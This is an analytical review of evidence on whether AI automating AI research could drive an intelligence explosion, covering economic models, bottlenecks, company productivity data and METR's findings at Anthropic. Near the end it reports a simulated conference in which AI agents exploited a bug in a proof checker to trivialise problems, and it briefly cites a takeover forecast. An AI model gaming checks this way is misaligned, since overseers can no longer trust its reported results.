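Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, so how far companies moved towards computing should show how easily it replaces people.

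In their baseline model, research uses people and raw computing power, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. If wages doubled relative to the price of computing, a company would use about six times as much computing per employee. On this estimate, thinking can replace computing fairly easily, and a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop an acceleration.

In their other model, experiments are close in size to the company's largest training runs, so each one needs more computation as those runs grow. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, people and experiments are perfect complements, and no amount of extra thinking would speed up progress without more experiments.

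The same shift in spending has opposite explanations under the two models. Suppose a company's research budget goes from half computing to two thirds computing. If computing got cheaper, the company was buying more of it in place of other inputs, as firms do with substitutes. If the company is really buying large experiments, and those got more expensive, it was paying more for something it couldn't do without.

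There is some evidence against the baseline. If only raw computing power mattered, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it moved σ from 2.58 to −0.10. The baseline estimate also depends on how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different calculation, σ fell to 0.89, which they describe as qualitatively similar, although it is just below the threshold. At that value, the cap is still more than 300-fold if the weights are equal.

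The data behind the experiments model are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant at every company for a decade. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 per cent of research and development computing and final training runs took 10 per cent. An error of a constant factor would not matter, but nobody knows whether the factor was constant.

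Much depends on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, the same chips can run a thousand tests instead of one. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems would be no better than people at making these predictions. If smarter systems were better at it, they would need fewer large experiments, and *a* would fall more slowly or not at all.

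In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team that reviewed the literature and ran some small tests reports that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate. Researchers could not simply scale them up from smaller versions. This is evidence that computing power holds research back, though it comes from a period when companies could expect more chips every year and had less reason to use them sparingly.

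Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so doubling their efficiency allows twice as many tests of a given kind as well as twice as many AI researchers. Neither input then limits the other, and the condition is again that λ exceeds β, whatever the value of σ. But this holds only if the tests can stay the same size. Whitfill and Wu point out that if each test has to be about as big as the largest training run the chips allow, better algorithms leave the number of tests unchanged.

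### Experiments on experiments

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill think better statistics on the existing records will not settle the matter. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) shows how much depends on the choice of model. They estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of research spending at leading companies. If σ is 1, thinking then has a weight of one third, and r has to exceed 3 for automated research to accelerate on fixed hardware. Dividing their estimates of r by 3 puts all the central values below 1, although most started above it.

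One proposed experiment would give randomly chosen computing budgets to different researchers and compare how many improvements each finds. If researchers with a tenth of the chips found nearly as many improvements, computing power would be a weak bottleneck. Other proposed studies would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones, and measure how much past progress came from better data rather than better algorithms.

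These experiments would be much better evidence than 27 observations in which prices, staff and training runs all changed together. But testing an algorithm at the largest scale requires enough chips for a training run of that size, which few organisations have. A budget trial with human researchers would also measure how well people cope with few chips, and AI researchers might cope better or worse.

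Ho and Whitfill mention another limit, unrelated to chips. Experiments take time, and some discoveries have to come before others. Jones's equation, however, sets no maximum on how much research can happen at once, so enough researchers could in principle produce any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative from the economist Phil Trammell, in which research effort and the existing level of software are complements. In that model, suddenly adding many researchers cannot produce huge progress at once. It is harder to estimate than Jones's simpler equation, which partly explains why most estimates still use Jones's.

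### Tasks that only people can do, and data

Human labour becomes the bottleneck if AI can do most research tasks but not all. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of AI systems that lack "taste", the judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing. If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and people must do a tenth of the work, the same people could support at most ten times as much research, even with unlimited AI copies. If AI learned to do half of that remaining work, the limit would rise to twenty times.

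More capable AI can therefore ease this bottleneck in a way that more efficient AI cannot. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this difference, treating research tasks as complements. Each 1 per cent rise in the level of technology increases the research that AI does per unit of computing by a fixed percentage, and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by another fixed percentage. The model leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, so it cannot show whether a loop that no longer needed people would then run short of chips.

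Data could also run short. Reed argues that the internet contains few records of negotiating or managing. Those abilities lie outside AI research, but a lack of good data could slow the core loop too. Cunningham and colleagues counter with a 2024 finding by Ho and others that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same amount of data. If that continues, better algorithms will partly make up for the lack of data. But if past gains came mostly from better data, Ho and Whitfill would lower their estimate of the chance of an explosion.

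### Growth spurts

A bottleneck can also lie within model training itself. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of training than others, which they think will probably cause "growth spurts", or temporary periods of acceleration.

Their training process with two stages, only one of which AI can improve, shows how a spurt of progress ends. If each stage initially uses one unit of resources, making the improvable stage ten times more efficient cuts the total from 2 units to 1.1. A second tenfold improvement cuts it to 1.01 and a third to 1.001, so the overall gain is still less than twofold. At the start, a 1 per cent saving on the improvable stage reduced the total by 0.5 per cent. Once that stage is a thousand times more efficient, the same percentage saving reduces the total by only 0.001 per cent.

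If AI later learned to cut the other stage's resource use to a tenth, the total would fall from 1.001 to 0.101, almost a tenfold gain at once. Progress would then come in bursts, with pauses while AI could not improve whichever stage used the most resources.

Some processes also have little room to improve. A kernel, the low-level code that does the arithmetic on a chip, can at most double its efficiency if it already runs at 50 per cent. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing a new kind of network. Rapid gains in the easily checked parts would therefore be weak evidence that the whole loop would keep accelerating.

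### When AI also supplies the chips

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips. But AI could design better chips, and robots could build more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares these routes with the software loop. The last column gives the possible growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

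| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Rough odds that the loop would accelerate alone | Room to grow before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new system | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip companies | Many months to refit factories and make the new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Building and running factories, including mining the materials | Years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000-fold on Earth |

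Forethought puts the odds at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together and at about 90 per cent for all three loops, before allowing for regulation or conflict. These estimates are judgements, and the figure for chip technology depends on the steep historical gains in computing power per dollar continuing as chips approach physical limits.

If robots can do all the work of making robots and factories, twice as many robots can build twice as many in the same time, so production grows at a steady percentage rate even without new ideas. Any improvement in the robots makes that growth accelerate. Scarce materials would slow growth, though Forethought points out that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. The argument's weak point is its assumption that robots can do all the work. If people still had to do a tenth of the mining or construction, the number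 of workers would limit production just as it limits research.

The loops that Forethought thinks most likely to accelerate are also the slowest, so a shortage of chips might delay an acceleration by years without preventing it. In one scenario Forethought finds fairly plausible, software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows, and the chip loops later drive progress at a gentler pace. Forethought also describes a scenario in which software and chip design are not enough for an acceleration. Growth then starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and picks up as AI takes over production.

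### When AI pays for its own growth

An AI company can buy more chips without waiting for robots to make them. Cunningham and colleagues describe economic loops that can run through the whole economy or through one company's revenue, and they regard the effect as already evident for a single company.

Their condition adds the contribution of the core loop to those of two economic loops. In the first, revenue buys computing power and data for training, which directly make AI more capable. In the second, revenue buys computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers, which speeds up the search for algorithms. Suppose the core loop contributes 0.5, as in Naam's case, 1 per cent more capability raises output by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more of both training computing power and data raises capability by 0.7 per cent. The first economic loop then contributes 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, which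 brings the total to 0.85. Growth accelerates only if the total exceeds 1, so the second economic loop would have to contribute more than 0.15.

This calculation assumes that 1 per cent more output brings 1 per cent more new chips and data. That is reasonable for one company, which can buy more without raising prices much. The assumption is less plausible for all AI companies together if chip factories take years to build.

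*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an innovation network, in which research in one sector, such as software, makes research in others, such as chips, more productive. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

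Two sectors that would each slow down alone can accelerate together. Suppose 1 per cent better software speeds up software progress by 0.7 per cent and chip progress by 0.4 per cent, while 1 per cent better chips speed up chip progress by 0.6 per cent and software progress by 0.4 per cent. Each sector's effect on itself is below the threshold of 1, but their combined strength, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these four numbers, is about 1.05.

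According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth is explosive if every dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. In an ordinary economy, diminishing returns to capital prevent this, because each extra machine adds less output when the number of workers stays the same. AI weakens that limit by letting capital do some of the workers' tasks.

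Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, with values chosen to match trends in AI progress. When AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. The 5 per cent is surprising because it suggests that a little automation elsewhere could be enough if software research is fully automated.

The six years depend on several assumptions. The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so it does not predict when the six years would begin. It also relies on trends in AI progress, which may partly reflect growth in computing power that a loop would have to sustain on its own. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, but the result might not hold if people had to keep doing the hardest tasks for some time.

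As Ord showed, a singularity also needs the time per round of improvement to shrink toward zero, but Forethought estimates that building a chip factory takes years. The simulation is better evidence that modest automation outside software could push the combined loops over the threshold than it is of what would happen in the sixth year.

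## What AI development in 2025 and 2026 shows about the present balance

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI can already accelerate its own improvement. They leave out the feedback loops that run through chips and the wider economy, because those are slow, and consider only the core loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham, who both worked on the estimate, call it "very loose" and a first draft. It is still useful because it shows which numbers the answer depends on.

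### Three factors that must multiply to more than 1

The estimate is the product of three factors:

- the return to research, r, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable, for which they have almost no evidence
- the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, which is about 6.5 on the e^ECI scale

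The product is the strength of the core loop, or a/p in the terms used for Good's problem. Progress accelerates by itself if this product exceeds 1. The two known factors multiply to 6.5, so the unmeasured one must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra ECI point must increase research effort by about 15 per cent. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, made its research 15 per cent more productive.

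Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. When r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, so progress keeps its pace only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. They assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, brought no gain, since studies at the time found no clear benefit. They spread the fourfold gain over the 16 points between that model and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives 9 per cent a point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by 48 per cent instead of 100. The loop's strength would be 0.56, and each doubling would take about 35 per cent longer than the last. They conclude that the loop cannot yet sustain an acceleration but is probably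 getting stronger.

### How easily the result changes

If research effort triples each year, published rates of algorithmic progress give values of r from 0.83 to 2.1 for training at the scale of leading companies. The threshold rises to about 18.5 per cent a point at an r of 0.83 and falls to about 7 per cent at 2.1. A gain of 9 per cent is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration if r is above about 1.8.

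The r value of 2.1 comes from an estimate of progress in 2026, when companies were also using far more AI for research. If the extra AI made total research effort grow 40 per cent faster, r would be 1.5 and the strength of the loop 0.84. The reversal therefore depends on very fast progress without a matching rise in effort.

The fourfold gain is even less certain than r. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff in which the median answer was also about four, but the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) cites an estimate of 1.6 by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

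AI progress also depends on computing power, so Todd estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. According to him, Anthropic estimates that even making its researchers four times as productive would less than double the pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about their own figure of 9 per cent, so it is closer to an upper limit than a central estimate.

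The table shows the strength of the loop if the 16 points sped up research as a whole by each of these amounts.

| Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point | Strength if research sped up 4 times | Strength if 2 times | Strength if 1.2 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 18.5% | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

Only one of the nine cases is above 1, the one that combines the highest return with the staff's own estimate. The calculation also mixes two models, since the survey asked about Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-point gap is for Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain would work out to 12 per cent per point if the right gap were 12 points, and 7 per cent if it were 20.

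Another way to estimate the missing factor is to multiply γ (the value of extra capability relative to extra copies) by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. If γ is 0.3, the top of its estimated range, that share would have to be about half for the factor to reach 15 per cent. If γ is 0.15, the factor would fall just short even if the entire budget went on running AI researchers.

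### Naam's estimate in 2026

Naam returned to the subject in September 2026 with *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, which estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he means strength in the same sense as Cunningham and colleagues, the loop's present strength is between 0.1 and 0.2. Their factors give the same range if r is 1 and a tenth of research spending goes to running AI researchers, because each ECI point then adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort.

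He reaches the same conclusion as in 2014, but now argues from AI companies' data instead of a comparison with chemistry. In an October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he writes that improving AI "faces diminishing returns at every step". In 2014 he doubted that anyone would pay for a strong AI, but he now expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point. However, he has become more sceptical about how strong this self-improvement loop is. His old square law, with a at 1 and p at 2, gave the loop a strength of 0.5, so it needed only to double to reach 1.

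Naam divides AI self-improvement into five types, ranging from AI that makes human researchers more productive, through growing autonomy with diminishing returns, to a runaway loop. He thinks companies have made real progress on the first two types, since AI helps their staff and large models can train smaller ones. He doubts the runaway type will arrive without a major conceptual breakthrough.

Naam's main evidence is OpenAI's published data on how often its models complete research tasks of different lengths. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. By contrast, Naam works out from ECI scores that two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, should manage METR's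 tasks of about 4 and 11 hours at the same 80 per cent success rate. Those tasks are 16 and 44 times as long.

Naam admits that METR's tasks have clear goals and definite answers, whereas OpenAI's researchers give models whatever they are working on. As models improve, the researchers may also give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. The gap is still good evidence that benchmarks overstate how long AI can do research alone. It is weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because a model that needs help every 15 minutes could still multiply what a researcher gets done.

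In the October article, Naam argues that running many agents at once solves many problems faster but adds little to the ability to solve hard ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR that supports this view. METR paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which programmers compete. Human contributors' work cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents found their first gains more cheaply, but hardly improved further once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The result for the agents comes from a single run. If this result is typical, adding copies brings diminishing returns much sooner than adding people does.

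The blogger Noah Smith published both of Naam's articles and collected the replies in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion, 2026). The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree with Naam. They find that AI progress has sped up but each unit of it costs more than the last, and they conclude from their own model that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. He points out that AI models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and argues that persistence also helps in AI research, by finding easy gains that people have missed.

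Patel's comparison is reasonable for tasks like speeding up code, where a program can check each attempt in seconds. It is less convincing for designing new kinds of model, where checking an attempt may require a large training run. Naam himself expects superhuman performance in fields such as mathematics, where checking is easy and reliable, so the dispute is about how much of AI research can be checked that way.

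Smith doubts the argument matters much in practice. In his introduction to Naam's September article, he writes that AI is improving so quickly that it will probably be far better than people at most things by 2040, with or without an intelligence explosion.

### What the companies report about AI doing AI research

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

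Claude may write most of the code without speeding up research by much. Suppose writing code took half of a researcher's time and Claude now does 80 per cent of it without using any of that time. The same work then takes 60 per cent as long, so output rises by a factor of 1.7, close to Greenblatt's estimate. If coding took only a quarter of the time, the factor would be 1.25.

Claude has improved most on tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

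In another test, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. Its researchers found 129 moments at which a colleague had taken a wrong turn in an investigation, showed Claude only what had happened before that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared Claude's suggestion with what the colleague had done. It preferred the suggestion in 51 per cent of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues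 list this among the best evidence for acceleration. The improvement over time is informative, but the 64 per cent is not a fair comparison with people, because Anthropic chose moments at which the person had done badly.

Naam describes an Anthropic graph in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of the company's AI research tasks but completes none autonomously.

OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such a system would have to work reliably on its own on tasks far longer than the 15-minute ones in Naam's figures.

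### Heavy use and a steady index

The ECI showed little effect from any of this through the first half of 2026. Naam quotes a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that each five-point rise in the ECI corresponds to a doubling of METR's time horizon, and Anthropic says that time horizons double roughly every four months. Together these imply a rise of about 15 points a year. Todd writes that Epoch AI dates the current trend to early 2024, when progress sped up, and that outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on that trend. AI systems doing research can hardly have caused the 2024 speedup, since coding agents were not in wide use until 2025.

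The ECI, which *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares to IQ, has no natural unit, so a straight line on it does not have to mean a steady pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tests for a change of pace with several measures, and uses the logarithm of METR's time horizon so that past progress falls roughly on a straight line. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, the ECI has risen by about the same number of points for each doubling of training computation, across many orders of magnitude. A steady rise in the ECI therefore suggests that effective compute, which combines better algorithms with more computation, is growing at a steady percentage rate.

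Researchers could use AI heavily without speeding up progress. Improvements may be getting harder to find, so that AI's extra work only maintains a pace that would otherwise have fallen. A one-time gain in productivity also speeds up progress only temporarily. If r is 1 and research effort quadruples once and stays there, algorithmic efficiency ends up four times as high as it would have been. If efficiency normally triples each year, that is about fifteen months of extra progress, after which the old pace returns.

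A bottleneck would look the same from outside as rising difficulty. Anthropic writes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still takes computing power, and it expects human review to hold up development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. More chips or better automatic checking would raise the pace if a bottleneck were the cause, but would bring only a temporary gain if the cause were rising difficulty.

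The effect may also be delayed. An improvement that an AI system finds in spring can't raise a public score until a model has been trained with it, tested and released. The ECI of mid-2026 mostly reflects research from months earlier, when the agents were weaker. This is the only one of the three explanations under which progress should speed up without any change in how companies work.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

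Evidence for a delay appeared in November 2026, after METR had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic's invitation examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for more kinds of error, METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

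Unreleased models account for much of the difference from the public record. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but the internal models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026, do not fit that pattern. Todd had seen a hint of this in the spring. Claude Mythos Preview was on trend on the public index, but on Anthropic's index it was about six months of progress ahead of its predecessor after only two months. At the time, he thought chance or an unusually large training run was the more likely explanation.

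METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the faster progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), reports that METR also considered a hiring spree, new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the present speed-up.

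Outsiders cannot check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, though METR wrote that it saw none that would prevent further progress. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He says the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much".

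The finding is also narrower than a claim that AI progress has doubled. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that it covers "well specified tasks" at one company and that METR's own staff disagreed on some points. Such tasks are the easiest for AI to practise and check, so the result could reflect faster progress in narrow capabilities. McCandlish adds that, according to METR, AI cannot yet by itself make the most important contributions to training a model.

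Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes for himself, reports another objection in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). Some sceptics, including researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, think the gains are driven by Anthropic's spending on computing power, which is growing even faster than its models' capability. METR's finding about training runs addresses only part of this objection, because experiments and AI researchers also run on chips.

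Anthropic set a threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. Shortly before METR's report came out, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who interprets her colleagues' findings as showing that the company has already crossed it.

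METR also polled staff informally. People using the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. With r at 1, a gain of nearly 12 times over 16 ECI points would just meet the threshold of Cunningham and colleagues, but the new model is more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At 15 points a year, models would have gained about 25 points by October 2026, so a twelvefold gain works out at about 10 per cent a point, or less if models improved faster. Even at face value, and before any allowance for the rest of research, the staff's answers imply a gain per point below the 15 per cent threshold.

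### What a doubled pace implies

Many forecasters reacted strongly. *Quickly, There's No Time* by Mowshowitz reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. These forecasts rely partly on METR's report, so they add little independent evidence about the loop. A loop well below the threshold can also double the pace.

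Suppose that growing numbers of staff and chips would add 10 ECI points a year without help from AI. If the loop has a strength of 0.5, those 10 points speed up research enough to add 5 more, those 5 add another 2.5, and so on, until the pace settles at 20 points a year. In general, a loop with a strength below 1 multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − strength). The neutron count in Fermi's pile rose and levelled off in the same way while k was below 1.

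On this reasoning, METR's figure of 1.9 implies a strength of 0.47, and its range of 1.3 to 3 implies 0.23 to 0.67. If AI caused only 80 per cent of the extra speed, the pace without it would have been 1.18 times the old one, and the central estimate of the strength falls to 0.38. The estimate of 0.56 by Cunningham and colleagues would make progress about 2.3 times as fast, within METR's range. Naam's recent estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 would make it only 11 to 25 per cent faster, below that range. His 2014 square law, with a strength of 0.5, would make it exactly twice as fast. Anthropic's acceleration is therefore evidence against his recent estimate, but it fits the assumptions of his original argument well.

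This calculation may understate the loop's strength because it assumes the new pace is settled. A loop that had only recently passed a strength of 1 would also double the pace on its way up, and METR thinks AI's contribution has been growing. The calculation could instead overstate the loop's strength. AI does more of the research partly because companies give it more chips to run on, as OpenAI did with its coding agents, and those chips are an input from outside the loop. If they explain much of what METR attributes to AI, the loop would be weaker on a fixed set of computers than the doubled pace suggests.

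## Whether exponents measured below human level hold above it

Researchers have estimated the return to research from work that people did, lately with AI's help, on machines that could not have done it as well alone. An intelligence explosion would take place mostly under the opposite conditions, with machines doing the research and doing it better than people. Carrying the estimates over requires an argument like this one:

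1. The exponents come from research that people did on systems less able than themselves.
2. Nothing that affects the exponents changes when the systems reach human level.
3. So the exponents keep the same values above human level.

Both camps use this argument, though few people spell it out. Thorstad relies on it to apply evidence from chips and drugs to self-improving AI, and Forethought relies on it to do the same with evidence from image recognition and chess programs. If step 2 fails, both lose much of their evidence, but that alone would not show whether progress above human level would be faster or slower than the estimates imply.

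Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI researchers and experiments into one quantity, research effort, and openly assume that all of it acts on algorithms in the same way. This lets them use records of human research to predict what AI research will do. They also say that their way of measuring the return to research suits steady growth, and that they do not expect it to hold if self-improvement makes growth unsteady. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that recursive self-improvement has no historical precedent to fit a forecast to.

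### More researchers and better ones

Economists have measured only one of the two exponents. They have not measured the design exponent a, which describes what happens when a designer becomes more intelligent. The studies of chips, crops and software varied the number of researchers, whose brains stayed much the same.

Applying the result to smarter machines requires an estimate of how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency, if it goes into better thinking, is worth having 2 to 3.9 times as many copies. Suppose the return to research, measured by counting researchers, is 0.6 and AI labour is the only input. Progress then slows at the low end of that range, where the loop's strength is about 0.6, and accelerates at the high end, where it is about 1.2, but the historical record would be the same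 in both cases.

The number of researchers would also exceed the measured range. Forethought expects that soon after AI systems can do all of AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers. Research effort on chips took 43 years to grow eighteenfold, and a thousandfold rise within months might cause far more duplication. The exponent λ accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. If it were 0.8 at that scale, a thousand times as many researchers would speed up progress about 250-fold, compared with 32-fold if it were 0.5.

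Genewein and colleagues see the same eighteenfold rise in chip research as a reason to expect fast progress. A company could match it within hours by moving computers from other work to run about 20 times as many artificial researchers. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a bit more than a year of growth would supply enough compute to run the extra researchers.

That comparison is fair for a company that keeps buying chips. But the tenfold figure is the product of better chips (1.5 times a year), more spending on them (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times), rounded down. A loop running on a fixed set of computers would have only the gain from algorithms, and would have to achieve it without the growth in staff and computing power that produced it in the past.

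### Automation changes the equation

Growth could follow a different pattern even if λ and β stayed the same. Better algorithms don't increase the number of human researchers, but they add AI labour once machines do the research. Ord uses Jones's equation to show that this raises the exponent on algorithmic efficiency from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β.

If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms speeds up progress by 0.2 per cent while people do the research, so the growth rate falls as algorithms improve. Once AI does the research, the same improvement speeds up progress by 1.2 per cent, so the growth rate rises.

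Thorstad's examples all come from industries where people did the research. Those industries' need for ever more researchers is good evidence about β, but poor evidence about what the growth curve would look like if AI systems replaced the people. Replacing them would change the curve even if the AI systems were only as good as an average researcher, provided that they could do the whole job.

### What is special about human level

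Step 2 has some support. No training algorithm contains a term for human level. The body's energy supply and the width of the birth canal limit the size of the human brain, but neither affects how hard the next improvement to a program will be. Machines also passed people at arithmetic long before chess, and at chess long before Go. If human level were itself a barrier, it should have shown up when machines passed people in some of these skills.

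The broadest data come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen by about the same number of points with each doubling of training computation, for weak and strong models alike. Cunningham and colleagues infer from this that the response of capability to better algorithms is probably constant too.

The inference has gaps, some of which the paper points out. It treats better algorithms and more computation as interchangeable, although new algorithms have helped large training runs most. The paper also calls for new estimates that include models from after 2024. In addition, people wrote the benchmarks behind the index and know the right answers, so a straight line on these tests is good evidence only that the trend holds up to human level. The line also covers just one of the three factors that determine the strength of the loop.

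Human level may be special simply because people wrote the training data. A language model can approach human ability by learning from text about things people have already worked out, but no such text exists for what they have not. Genewein and colleagues call this possible obstacle the abstraction barrier. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on science from before Newton. They find it highly improbable that it could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. If they are right, AI systems are improving quickly on benchmarks because the benchmarks cover what people already know, and progress will not continue at the same speed beyond human reasoning.

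In the terms of Good's problem, p would jump at human level. Suppose a is 1 throughout, and p is 0.8 below human level and 1.6 above it. Each doubling of intelligence would then take 0.87 times as long as the previous one below human level, and 1.5 times as long above it. Anyone who measured p only below human level would forecast an explosion, but the acceleration would end at human level.

The thought experiment is less decisive than it seems, because no single person in 1650 could have reasoned their way to general relativity either. That took many people more than two centuries of building instruments, running experiments and arguing, whereas the imagined model has only what it has read. Alexander Lerchner, the co-author who proposed the barrier, bases it on the philosophical claim that computation cannot discover new concepts without a being that has experiences. Even if that claim is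 false, reading may not be enough. A system would then have to form concepts from raw observations and test them on the world, and progress might slow to the pace of experiments.

Genewein and colleagues think AI could surpass people despite the barrier, because many fast copies could together go far beyond human ability even if no single copy did. They cite recent AI work, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check. These results count against the idea that AI can only repeat what people have written, though mathematicians had already supplied the concepts.

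Checking a system's work also gets harder above human level. Below it, people can compare the system's answers with their own. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference at which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it rewrite a problem into a trivial one. The trick spread to other agents, though some protested. A loop that rewarded such proofs would raise its scores rapidly without improving its real ability. Past estimates of p come from fields where people could usually tell whether an improvement was real, so they leave out most of this difficulty.

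### Chess and Go beyond the champions

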